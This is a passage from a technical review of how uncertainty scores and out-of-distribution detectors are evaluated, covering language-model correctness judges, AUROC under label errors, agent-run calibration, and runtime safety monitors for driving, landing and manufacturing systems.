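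### How the choice of correctness function changes the ranking

A researcher who can choose among correctness functions can also choose, knowingly or not, the one that favors a particular score. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much this could matter. For each uncertainty score, they searched for the correctness function that made it look best on question-answering data. They compared the outcome with an average over several language-model judges. The table shows how often a score came in the top three:

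| Score | Average over judges | Most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length-normalized probability (perplexity) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

The last row is the most worrying, because the length of an answer contains no direct information about what the model knows. Most reference answers in these data sets are one or two words long, so every additional word lowers the overlap. A word-overlap function therefore tends to mark long answers as wrong, which makes length appear to predict errors. The experiment shows what a researcher could achieve by choosing the function, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so on purpose.

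Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing failure AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, as large as many differences between scores. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging reduces random disagreement but can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

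They also tested tasks that a program can check exactly, including writing code that must pass unit tests and writing text under fixed constraints. In the second task, a good answer may have nothing in common with the reference. For these texts, most automated judges produced a ranking of the uncertainty scores that was unrelated to the ranking from the exact check. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, did better.

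### Which scores suffer from a poor judge

Ilia and Aziz compared automated judges with human ones. They collected answers from four small language models to 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. A person labeled each answer. The researchers then ranked seven uncertainty scores by failure AUROC, first using the human labels and then using each automated judge's labels.

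They sorted the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against the human labels. "Good" judges had an F1 above 0.7 and "bad" ones below 0.3. These are the average AUROCs for the scores that ranked first and last under human labels:

| Base model and questions | Best score: human | Good judges | Bad judges | Worst score: human | Good judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
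| Llama 8B, trivia | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3B, trivia | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 7B, trivia | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Llama 8B, unambiguous AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B, ambiguous AmbigQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Bad judges usually lowered the best score and often raised the worst, although they also raised the best score for Llama 3B on trivia. In the third row, entropy was the worst of the seven scores under human labels but ranked first or second on average under bad judges.

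Part of this pattern is a selection effect. Each test had only about 100 answers, so the score that ranked first probably did so partly by chance, given those labels. Any other set of labels would tend to lower its result and raise that of the score that ranked last. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 0.79 to 0.42.

A judge's F1 didn't fully predict how much its errors distorted the evaluation. Even judges with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 produced different rankings of the uncertainty scores, because it matters which answers a judge gets wrong. Wrongly rejecting answers in which the model was confident makes a good uncertainty score look worse than it is, while wrongly rejecting answers in which the model was unsure makes the score look better. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise testers to label a small sample by hand and check whether the judge's labels give the same ranking of uncertainty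 scores as the human labels.

### What random label errors do

Random mistakes by the judge can explain moderate losses of good scores, but not the largest losses or the gains of bad scores. Suppose that half of 1,000 answers are correct and that a judge mislabels 100 of them at random. AUROC compares answers labeled right with answers labeled wrong. In 81% of these pairs, both labels are true. In 1%, both are false, so the comparison runs backwards. In the remaining 18%, one label is false, which means that both answers are really right or both really wrong, and the score can do no better than chance. If the true AUROC is A, then on average

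measured AUROC = 0.81 · A + 0.01 · (1 − A) + 0.18 · 0.5 = 0.8 · A + 0.1

A true value of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, give the general rule for e random errors among N labels, half of them positive:

expected shift ≈ (e / N) · |2A − 1|

In the example, this is 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.06. A perfect score would drop by 0.10 to 0.90, and a useless one would stay at 0.50. Random errors therefore preserve the order of the scores on average but shrink the gaps between them. True values of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.74 and 0.70, a gap of 0.04, which is no larger than the variation Ielanskyi and colleagues found with one judge.

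Random judging errors can only pull AUROC toward 0.5. But the bad judges moved it from 0.79 to 0.42 for the best score on ambiguous questions, and from 0.67 to 0.96 for entropy with Qwen 7B, so in both cases their mistakes must have been related to the score. For entropy, answer length is a likely cause, since wordy answers fail an exact-match test and also vary more from one sample to the next.

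In the worst case, the judge mislabels the answers that most affect the AUROC. Amit and colleagues show that the shift can reach about 2e/N, or 0.20 in the example, whatever the true AUROC. With a judge that is 90% accurate, a score whose true AUROC is 0.80 could therefore have a measured AUROC anywhere from about 0.60 to 1.00.

### A benchmark without judges

Amit and colleagues avoid having to judge correctness by using tasks with a single correct answer, which a program computes in advance. In their benchmark, SALT, language models multiply matrices, predict the output of Python functions, translate DNA sequences by a fixed rule, draw logical conclusions and list all words of one kind from a passage. The models must put the final answer between specified markers. A program then splits the answer into units, such as the numbers in a matrix, and compares each with the correct unit in the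 same position.

Because the program generates new tasks on demand, models can't have memorized the answers. The long outputs also allow a finer test than short questions do. A user who receives a matrix with a few wrong numbers wants to know which ones to check, and a single confidence value for the whole matrix doesn't identify them.

The researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect lines much better than they did correct from incorrect single units. Within one answer, the AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so token probabilities would do little to help a user find the wrong number.

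Even with exact labels, it can be unclear what should count as an error. If a model leaves out the first of ten items, the other nine move up one place and all count as wrong, even though the model may have been rightly confident about each of them. Amit and colleagues defend this strict rule because a number in the wrong cell of a matrix really is an error. Their argument is weaker for a list of words, where the gap between lines and single units was also larger than in DNA translation.

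SALT also compares models that reason before they answer with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were about 78% more accurate, measured as the share of output units that were correct, but their confidence was worse at ranking errors below correct units. The paper reports a relative loss in AUROC of 23% in its main analysis and about 5% in an appendix.

Users would still encounter fewer silent failures despite the loss that Amit and colleagues warn about. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.71 while failure AUROC falls by 5%, from 0.75 to 0.71. The average rate of silent failures then falls from 0.24 to 0.10, by the identity for AUGRC given earlier. It would still fall to 0.13 if AUROC fell by 23%. The loss matters more to someone who has already chosen the reasoning model and wants to find its remaining errors.

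The tasks in SALT are unlike most of what people ask of language models. The ranking of token-probability scores on SALT agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Some everyday tasks also allow exact labels. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models rank 20 products or articles and counted an error when the item the user chose was not in the top ten. The order of eight uncertainty signals differed between two language models that ranked the same 4,000 cases.

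### Consistent errors

Exact labels show how many errors a score misses, but they don't help it catch them. *Position* argues that the usual scores for language models all miss the same kind of error because they are forms of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy sorts sampled answers into groups and measures how evenly the answers are spread across them. Graph-based scores link similar answers and estimate the number of separate groups. Neither compares an answer with anything outside the model. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, there is only one group and the entropy is zero, so semantic entropy does not flag the error.

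The paper also includes P(True), although this score uses only one answer. The evidence for including it is a plot in which the model's internal states separate into regions of high and low P(True). This evidence is weak because a classifier trained on correctness labels could produce the same plot. The argument is much stronger for scores that compare samples.

These scores also depend on settings unrelated to the question. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so agreement is always perfect and can't be used to rank questions by uncertainty. Different scores also pick out different questions as uncertain. *Position* listed the 10% of science questions that each of three scores rated most uncertain. For each pair of lists, it divided the number of questions on both by the number on at least one. The result for semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08.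 Two random lists of that size would give about 0.05, so these two lists had little in common.

One objection is that an uncertainty score should measure what the model believes. A model that firmly believes a falsehood should then get a high confidence score, and the fault lies in its training. *Position* accepts that measuring belief has uses in research, but argues that it doesn't protect users. Researchers also grade these scores against correct answers, so they already treat the scores as error detectors.

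A more practical objection is that consistent answers are usually right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, studied nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and general questions. Over the 36 combinations they tested, more consistent answers were more often correct.

Zollo and colleagues use agreement between answers to calibrate confidence without correctness labels. Their method takes two answers to each of many questions and checks whether they agree. If the two answers agree for 62 of 100 questions with similar token probabilities, the method assigns a confidence of about 0.62 to new answers in that range. At deployment it needs only one answer per question. They report that the method substantially improved calibration against true correctness.

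They also show exactly where the clustering objection applies. Among all answers that receive confidence C,

|accuracy − C| ≤ |average self-consistency − C| + |accuracy − average self-consistency|

Using more unlabeled questions can make the first term on the right small. The second term is the damage from consistent errors, and measuring it requires correctness labels. If answers with a confidence of 0.90 have an average self-consistency of 0.90 but an accuracy of 0.75, the confidence is 15 percentage points too high, however many samples the tester draws.

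*Position* is right that agreement can't expose an error the model makes consistently, but Zollo and colleagues show that agreement is still useful where such errors are uncommon. How common they are depends on the model and the questions, so a good result on school mathematics doesn't show that the same score is safe for legal or medical questions.

*Position* suggests fixing the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1% of correct answers, and measuring how many errors the score still catches. That would focus the test on clear warnings, but it takes a lot of data, since 0.1% of 1,000 correct answers is a single false alarm. The paper also favors training error detectors on correctness labels. Such a detector uses outside information, but it would need the hold-out test described in the previous section to show that it hasn't merely learned to recognize one set of questions.

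### Questions without an answer

The nearest counterpart to an outlier test uses questions that the model can't answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues used two existing datasets, Known-Unknowns, which contains questions whose answers are unknown or disputed, and SQuADv2, which pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer. The label comes from the question, so nobody has to judge the model's text. In a third test, they shuffled a growing share of the words in a passage and checked whether uncertainty rose too.

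The scores that did well on ordinary questions didn't always do well here. Length normalization made scores worse in nearly every other setting but helped detect shuffled passages. Answer length was also a strong signal of shuffling. No score was best on all tasks, as was also found with image detectors.

Labels that come from the question can also cause scoring errors. If a model answers "Nobody knows" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, and the test counts this as a miss even though the answer is right. A question may have no answer in its passage but a well-known one in the model's training data. As with CLIP and rare animals, testers often can't tell what a language model doesn't know.

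An abstention test instead measures behavior, by counting how often the model declines to answer. It must include answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because otherwise a model that always declines would get a perfect score. Suppose a model declines 160 of 200 unanswerable questions and 80 of 800 answerable ones. It has invented answers to 40 unanswerable questions, but the 80 refusals on answerable ones aren't necessarily mistakes. If the tester makes the model answer those 80 questions and it gets 60 wrong, the refusals prevented 60 errors and lost only 20 correct answers.

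Zollo and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which the later stages of training made reasoning models overconfident and poor at abstaining. More accurate models aren't reliably better calibrated. In SALT, calibration error fell as accuracy rose among the 34 models with an accuracy below 0.6, but it rose with accuracy among the 16 more accurate models.

Calibration alone also can't stop a model from inventing facts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated language model must sometimes make false statements about facts of a kind that appear only once in the training data. The minimum rate of these errors rises with the share of such facts in the data. A system can avoid the errors only by not answering from memory, such as by declining to answer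 or looking the fact up.

### Agents that act over many steps

A language model used as an agent takes a series of actions. To change a customer's flight, for example, it may ask questions and call the airline's software. Its last message may wrongly state that the booking has changed, so confidence in that message isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines the target as the uncertainty of the entire run, which should predict whether the run succeeds. Under this definition, a single question and answer is a run with one step.

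Calibrated confidence values for the individual steps of a run don't guarantee a calibrated value for the whole run. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the run, but the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

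For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When a run has two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it succeeds 81% of the time if the steps are independent and 85.5% of the time if the correlation ρ between them is 0.5. The difference grows with the number of steps. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the run succeeds 36% of the time if the steps are independent and 95% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

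Real steps depend on each other. In ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks, Lin and colleagues found positive dependence between steps for both models they tested, and the product was too pessimistic beyond the first few steps. Amit and colleagues found a similar effect within single long answers. When they corrupted earlier parts of a DNA translation, the model made more mistakes later, even though the correct later output depends only on the input.

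The product is also valid only if one failed step ruins the run, but many agents detect a failed call and try again. Lin and colleagues therefore propose comparing the agent's confidence with the final outcome at several checkpoints and computing calibration error separately for each. If the checkpoints were pooled, underconfidence early in the runs could cancel out overconfidence later, as can happen within a single bin of ECE.

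They tested this on four models with up to 50 steps per run. Pooling did hide overconfidence at late checkpoints. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. A long run is often a sign of trouble, so a score has to beat this baseline before we can conclude that it measures anything about the agent's knowledge.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well the scores for single answers carry over to agents. Five models worked on four sets of tasks, three of them in customer service with a simulated customer. The benchmarks decided whether a run had succeeded, mostly by checking actions and the final state of a database. For the scores based on agreement, each agent repeated its task three more times. The table gives the failure AUROC of each family, averaged over the combinations of model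 and task set:

| Family of scores | Additional runs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's rating of its own run | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | 3 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between the final messages | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement between outcomes, according to another model | 3 | 0.686 |

The averages for the first three families are too favorable because they use the best score in each combination, chosen after the results were known. This helps families with many versions the most, and the last two families have only one score each. Token probabilities did poorly even with more than a dozen versions to choose from, while self-rating had only two. Self-rating is therefore the better choice among the scores that need no additional runs, although P(True) ranged from 0.225 to 0.659 across models on the airline tasks.

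Token probabilities were unreliable because their results depended on how the turns of a run were combined. For one model on the telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each action over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first turn gave 0.228, so the score was usually higher for failed runs. Some of this variation is chance, since the task sets contain only 50 to 200 tasks and many intervals span about 0.2. But in 21 of the 240 results for token probabilities, the whole interval lay below 0.5.

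Agreement between runs failed as an uncertainty estimator in the way *Position* predicts. One model succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of its repeated runs failed too. For this model, agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.342, but this figure is imprecise because only 12 runs succeeded.

All of these scores come after the run ends, when the agent may already have canceled the wrong flight. Repeating a task three times is also possible only in a simulation or where the actions can be undone. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a version that could work during a run. They kept the conversation fixed and sampled only the agent's next action several times. On the airline tasks, this version's AUROC was at most 0.588.

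## Tests inside complete systems

A high AUROC does not make a car or a clinic safer by itself. The system also needs a suitable threshold, an alarm that comes in time, and a fallback that does better than the base model on the rejected inputs. Henriksson and colleagues, who proposed the supervisor for car cameras described at the start, defined six test cases and seven metrics for comparing supervisors. The simplest case tests handwritten digits against characters from other alphabets, and the hardest ones test real daytime driving against night and rain. Five of the metrics, including AUROC, measure only how well the score separates inliers from outliers. The other two concern the system:

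- the coverage, introduced earlier, at which accuracy on a mix of inliers and outliers returns to the base model's original level
- the largest coverage at which the system accepts no outlier at all

The metrics were tested on three of the six cases. In one, the base model classified 91.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding an equal number of outliers from Tiny ImageNet halved this accuracy to about 46%, because any answer to an outlier counts as wrong. Even a perfect supervisor could restore 91.9% accuracy only at a coverage (the share of images answered) of 50% or less. The softmax score, which had an AUROC of 0.857, restored it at a coverage of about 23%. At that coverage, the system answers about 4,500 of the 20,000 images and gets about 4,200 right, fewer than half of the 9,190 that the classifier can get right.

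No threshold excluded every outlier. Even when the supervisor rejected 95% of the inliers, it accepted 0.22% of the outliers, or 22 images. Some of these may belong to the classes that Tiny ImageNet shares with CIFAR-10, and a single such image can make it impossible to exclude every outlier.

The 23% also depends on the share of outliers. With 100 outliers instead of 10,000, accuracy would fall only to 91.0%, and the supervisor would have to reject far fewer images to restore it. An engineer therefore has to estimate how common outliers will be before using this metric to predict a real system's coverage.

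In the two other cases, an autoencoder trained on sunny highway driving distinguished it from both fog and city streets with an AUROC of 1. It accepted no outliers at coverages of 50% and 62%, the shares of inliers in the two tests. The autoencoder had no base model to supervise, so the experiment could not show whether it would have prevented wrong predictions.

The distributions of its scores showed that city streets scored much closer to the highway than fog did, a difference that AUROC missed. An AUROC of 1 means only that some threshold separates the two groups, and the engineer has to choose a threshold before the outliers arrive. Suppose highway images score between 1 and 2, city streets between 3 and 4, and fog between 8 and 10. A threshold of 5, chosen with fog in mind, would catch all the fog images and miss every city street.

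### More accurate networks and missed outliers

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) studied how a supervisor's performance changes as its base model improves. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, each in three ways, and tested two supervisors after every ten passes through the training data. One used the softmax score. The other was OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class whose probability depends on how far the network's outputs are from their usual values for each known class.

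AUROC rose almost linearly with the network's accuracy. Better training raised DenseNet's accuracy from 89.8% to 94.6% and the AUROC of its softmax score from 0.824 to 0.875. But the most accurate networks missed more outliers at the threshold that rejects 95% of inliers. DenseNet's share of missed outliers rose from 0.15% to 0.49%. (The published table seems to have swapped the headings for this rate and for precision, and these figures correct for that.) The researchers suggest that networks become overconfident when they fit the training images too closely, and that the overlap between the two collections adds to the effect.

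This finding concerns the few outliers that get the network's highest confidence scores. Hardly any system would use a threshold that rejects 95% of inliers. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of inliers, the supervisor detected 42% of outliers with the more accurate DenseNet and 26% with the less accurate one. The more accurate network was therefore safer at an ordinary threshold, and worse only for a system that has to be extremely strict.

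The coverage at which accuracy returned to its original level fell from 46.6% to 41.8%, but the better network's original accuracy, and therefore its target, was also higher. Comparing both networks at the same target accuracy, such as 90%, would have been fairer. The coverages are also not comparable with the 23% from the earlier paper, because the later paper must have used a different mixture or calculation. Two of its coverages for the other network, VGG16, are slightly above 50%, which is impossible with equal numbers of inliers and outliers.

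### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting an input passes the problem to a fallback, such as a specialist or a simpler program, which can also make mistakes:

system error rate = silent failure rate + share rejected × fallback's error rate on rejected inputs

Suppose a base model errs on 100 of 1,000 scans. The system rejects 200 scans, including 60 of the errors, and sends them to a specialist, so 40 silent failures remain. If the specialist misreads 5% of the rejected scans, the total falls to 50 errors. But the rejected scans may be hard for everyone. If the specialist misreads 35% of them, the total rises to 110, and the system is less accurate than the base model alone. The specialist improves accuracy only by misreading fewer than the 30% of rejected scans that the base model would have misread, and testing the detector alone doesn't show whether this happens.

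A fallback may also fail under the same conditions as the base model. If fog hides the road from the camera, a conventional program that steers by the same camera can't help. Henriksson and colleagues similarly question whether adding a supervisor that is itself a neural network improves safety at all, though they note that engineers often use two independently built components for the same job.

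*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for a monitored system:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety of an error-free model − safety with the monitor

availability cost = availability without the monitor − availability with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the base model alone. If safety is one minus the rate of silent failures, the monitor in the example has a safety gain of 0.06 and a residual hazard of 0.04. If availability is the share of scans that the base model reads correctly without help, the monitor lowers availability by 0.14, because it also rejected 140 correct readings.

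Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They placed three monitors in sequence. One checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approach the system was designed for. Another flags images whose brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is unusual compared with the training images. The last compares the network's internal outputs with those from correct detections during training.

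The monitors complement each other because they use different information. Blur changes the image but not the recorded position of the aircraft, so only the second and third monitors can react to it. The team tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training, and on copies with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

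Together the monitors rejected about half of the sources of error, but they reduced availability by about 0.3. That is a large reduction for removing half of the problem, but it was measured per image. A landing system receives many images during one approach, so it could probably tolerate a few scattered rejections. Fog, however, might cause it to reject every image in a row. The loss of availability per landing could therefore be much lower or higher than the loss per image.

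### Alarms that come too late

When a model controls a vehicle, its actions affect the inputs it receives next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander whose controller learned by trial and error. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and an anomaly begins at step 166. Five of the nine anomalies alter the recorded sensor data, for example by adding noise. The other four, such as a stuck engine command, act on the lander during the flight. The benchmark has to simulate these live, because a stuck engine changes where the lander goes.

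A detector's score may rise during a normal flight because the end of a flight differs from its beginning. Comparing scores from before and after a fault begins would then make this rise look like fault detection. Mittag and colleagues tested for this by treating step 166 of fault-free runs as the start of an anomaly. One detector, which measures how fast similar flight paths diverge, still reached an AUROC of 0.81.

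They therefore use a *matched-time comparison*, which compares each score after the start of the anomaly only with scores from the same period of a clean run that began from the same random seed. This lowered the mean AUROC of the flight-path detector from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance. The mean AUROC of the best detector, PEDM, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. PEDM uses an ensemble of networks to predict the lander's next state from its current state and the chosen action, and its score is the smallest prediction error in the ensemble.

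AUROC does not measure when the alarm sounds. For each anomaly, the benchmark also reports the average number of steps until the score first crosses the detector's threshold. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the time left after the anomaly begins. Four of the anomalies show how different the two results can be:

| Anomaly | Highest AUROC | Its delay in steps | Shortest delay in steps | AUROC of that detector |
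|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in how the lander moves | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297 | 27 (time-series features) | 0.899 |
| The same change, introduced gradually | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326 | 81 (time-series features) | 0.799 |
| The same change, only when the main engine fires | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334 | 146 (CUSUM) | 0.470 |
| Stuck engine command | 0.919 (density model) | 45 | 32 (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.889 |

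The time-series detector computes averages, slopes and similar summaries over the most recent steps. CUSUM adds up small deviations until the total becomes large.

PEDM is slow to raise an alarm because its threshold is the highest score on held-out clean data. Suppose clean scores usually lie between 1 and 3 but once reached 10, and scores after a fault lie between 4 and 8. AUROC is then almost perfect, but the alarm never sounds because no score after the fault exceeds 10. Lowering the threshold would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the steps after the fault would also flag 17% of the clean steps for the sudden change and 49% for the gradual change. A controller that switched to its fallback at every alarm would hardly ever operate normally.

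A short delay can also be misleading. CUSUM was the fastest detector for the change linked to the main engine, but its AUROC there was slightly worse than chance, so its alarms may have been unrelated to the fault. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would raise at least one within the 334 steps in about 97% of runs, with an average delay of about 96 steps. Seven of the eight real detectors had a longer average delay across all nine anomalies.

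Delays therefore need to be reported with the false alarm rate on clean runs at the same threshold. The paper's tables don't give this rate, although the benchmark's software records it. The results also come from one controller in one simulated environment, so the ranking of the detectors may not hold for a car or a robot arm.

Whether an alarm is early enough depends on the machine:

alarm delay + time the fallback needs ≤ time from fault to harm

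If the lander crashes 100 steps after the fault, an alarm after 297 steps is useless, however well the score separates faulty from clean flights. Computing the score also takes time. If one pass through a network takes 10 milliseconds, 50 dropout passes run one after another take half a second, during which a car at 20 meters per second travels 10 meters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews detectors across the whole development of such systems and found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

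Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting until a warning has lasted for several updates, but waiting adds to the delay. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that switches a self-driving car to a recovery plan when the normal plan fails its checks. In one simulated encounter, an uncertainty warning did not last for the three updates needed to intervene, and the car hit a pedestrian. A single encounter doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a score can react to a danger without the system intervening.

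### Simulations in which the alarm takes control

Mittag and colleagues computed the scores after each flight, so no alarm could prevent a crash. In a closed-loop test, the alarm can change what the vehicle does next. In *DeepGuard* (2021), Hussain, Ali and Hong ran such a test with three neural networks that steer a simulated car. They used a driving simulator that *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) had extended with rain, snow and changes between day and night. The 2019 study had used a similar detector to predict collisions and departures from the road, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

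Hussain and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of sunny driving from three tracks. Its reconstruction error rises in fog, rain or snow. When the system predicts from the trend in this error that the car will soon collide or leave its lane, it slows the car, applies the emergency brake or ends autonomous driving. The best version predicted 93% of these failures for one driving network, and 83% and 80% for the other two. The interventions prevented 89% of the predicted failures.

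This last figure leaves out the failures that the detector did not predict. The share of all failures that the system prevents is

share prevented = share predicted × share of predicted failures prevented

If the 89% applied equally to all three networks, the system would have prevented about 83%, 74% and 71% of all failures. That would still be a large improvement, but bad weather is a favorable test for this detector because it both changes the whole image and makes driving harder. An autoencoder may give no warning of a failure on a sunny road that looks like the training data. An emergency stop that keeps the car on a simulated track could also cause a rear-end collision in traffic.

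Another approach is to judge the planned action instead of the input. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, combined a neural network that plans the car's path with a conventional planner that follows explicit rules. For each path the network proposes, a separate component computes the risk from nearby vehicles, lane markings and rights of way. If the risk is too high, the conventional planner takes over. Like Guérin and colleagues, Janssen and colleagues argue that novelty is only a proxy for danger, and they add that uncertainty is too.

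In simulations where other vehicles, including emergency vehicles, ran a red light, the combined system had 89% fewer collisions than the network alone. This figure covers all collisions in the tested scenarios and is a more direct measure of safety than the figure from *DeepGuard*, which it matches only by coincidence.

However, the simulator gave the risk component information that a real car would have to estimate: the exact speed and lane of other vehicles, the map, and whether a vehicle was an emergency vehicle. The situations also matched rules that the researchers had written in advance, such as giving way to an emergency vehicle at a junction. The result is good evidence that switching planners can prevent collisions when the system has accurate information about its surroundings, but weaker evidence that it can do so in situations nobody has anticipated.

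Comparing the whole system with the network alone also can't show how much of the improvement comes from switching at the right moments, because the conventional planner might be better at these junctions anyway. A useful control would switch planners equally often but at random times. If that prevented nearly as many collisions, most of the improvement would come from the conventional planner, not from the timing of the alarm. Using the conventional planner all the time would show whether the network is needed in these situations.

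### Unequal costs and evidence from actual use

Most metrics treat a missed outlier and a false alarm as equally bad, or leave their costs open. Hodge and colleagues argue that in safety-critical systems a low rate of misses matters more than a high AUROC. But they also warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it. The better detector then depends on the ratio of the two costs:

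total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers. Detector A misses 5 of them and raises 1,980 false alarms, while detector B misses 20 and raises 198. If a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm, counted in false alarms, is 2,030 for A and 398 for B, so B is better. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the totals are 6,980 and 20,198, so A is better. The two detectors are equally good when a miss is about 119 times as harmful as a false alarm.

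The consequences of an error also vary from moment to moment. A needless stop in an empty parking lot wastes a few seconds, but one on a highway can injure people. Hodge and colleagues therefore want metrics that take the situation and the task into account. They repeat an example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, a general outlier detector may raise an alarm even though the color doesn't affect the robot's task.

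The review found that most research examines how outliers affect the machine-learning component rather than how the resulting errors spread through the rest of the system. A perception error may do no harm if another sensor corrects it, or may matter only when the car is turning. Hodge and colleagues note that a component that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

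There is little evidence from actual use. The experiments described here used stored images or simulators, and none tested a detector in everyday use in a hospital or on public roads. Hodge and colleagues describe the work on verifying OOD detection in safety-critical domains as limited. The simulations support the claim that an alarm with a good fallback can prevent the kinds of failures tested, but they can't show how many it would prevent in actual use.

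A field study would also have trouble counting silent failures. A specialist examines each scan that a hospital's system rejects and finds any mistake, but may not check the scans it accepts. The errors that matter most therefore stay hidden unless specialists also check a random sample of accepted scans, which has to be large if failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the system is wrong on fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted scans, specialists would have to check about 30,000 and find no errors.

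## Audits and standards

A company that wants to sell a system to hospitals or factories can't wait for years of failure data from actual use. Auditors have to judge the system beforehand from documents and tests, so they need a list of what the developer must show about each component. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, provide such a list, the AI Assessment Catalog. It comes from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, and first appeared in German in 2021. It divides reliability into five risk areas:

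- standard cases: wrong predictions on ordinary inputs
- robustness: noisy, damaged or manipulated inputs that the model should still process correctly
- interception of errors: inputs that the model can't be expected to process and that a detector should catch
- uncertainty estimation: confidence values that are unrealistic, unusable or missing
- control of dynamics: a loss of reliability over time

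Each area needs its own risk analysis, criteria and tests, so developers can't use high accuracy to make up for a missing detector. They may argue that a detector or an estimator is unnecessary, but they have to justify this in writing.

The developer also has to define which disturbances the model must handle and which the detector must catch. For an image classifier, the boundary between the two could be a certain amount of blur. Researchers disagree about whether a foggy image is an outlier, but in an audit the developer has to decide before the test.

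### The production line

The catalog's example for uncertainty estimation is an automated production line. Experts can inspect every finished product, which is expensive, or a model can assess the products from sensor data, which is less reliable. With an uncertainty estimate, the plant can use the model's assessment in clear cases and send the other products to inspectors. The estimate must be good enough that the plant neither rejects too many products nor inspects too many by hand.

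The catalog gives no numbers for this example. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) suggests a possible target for a similar plant, where fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave with a defect. Suppose a plant makes 100,000 products, and the model alone would pass 50 defective ones. Fewer than 10 can leave the plant under this target, so the estimator must send at least 41 of the 50 to the inspectors. If the inspectors overlook 10% of the defects they examine, it must send at least 45. If they also have time for only 3,000 products, the developer has two targets for the estimator, which must send them at least 90% of the defects that the model misses and at most 3% of all products.

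### Testing the outlier detector

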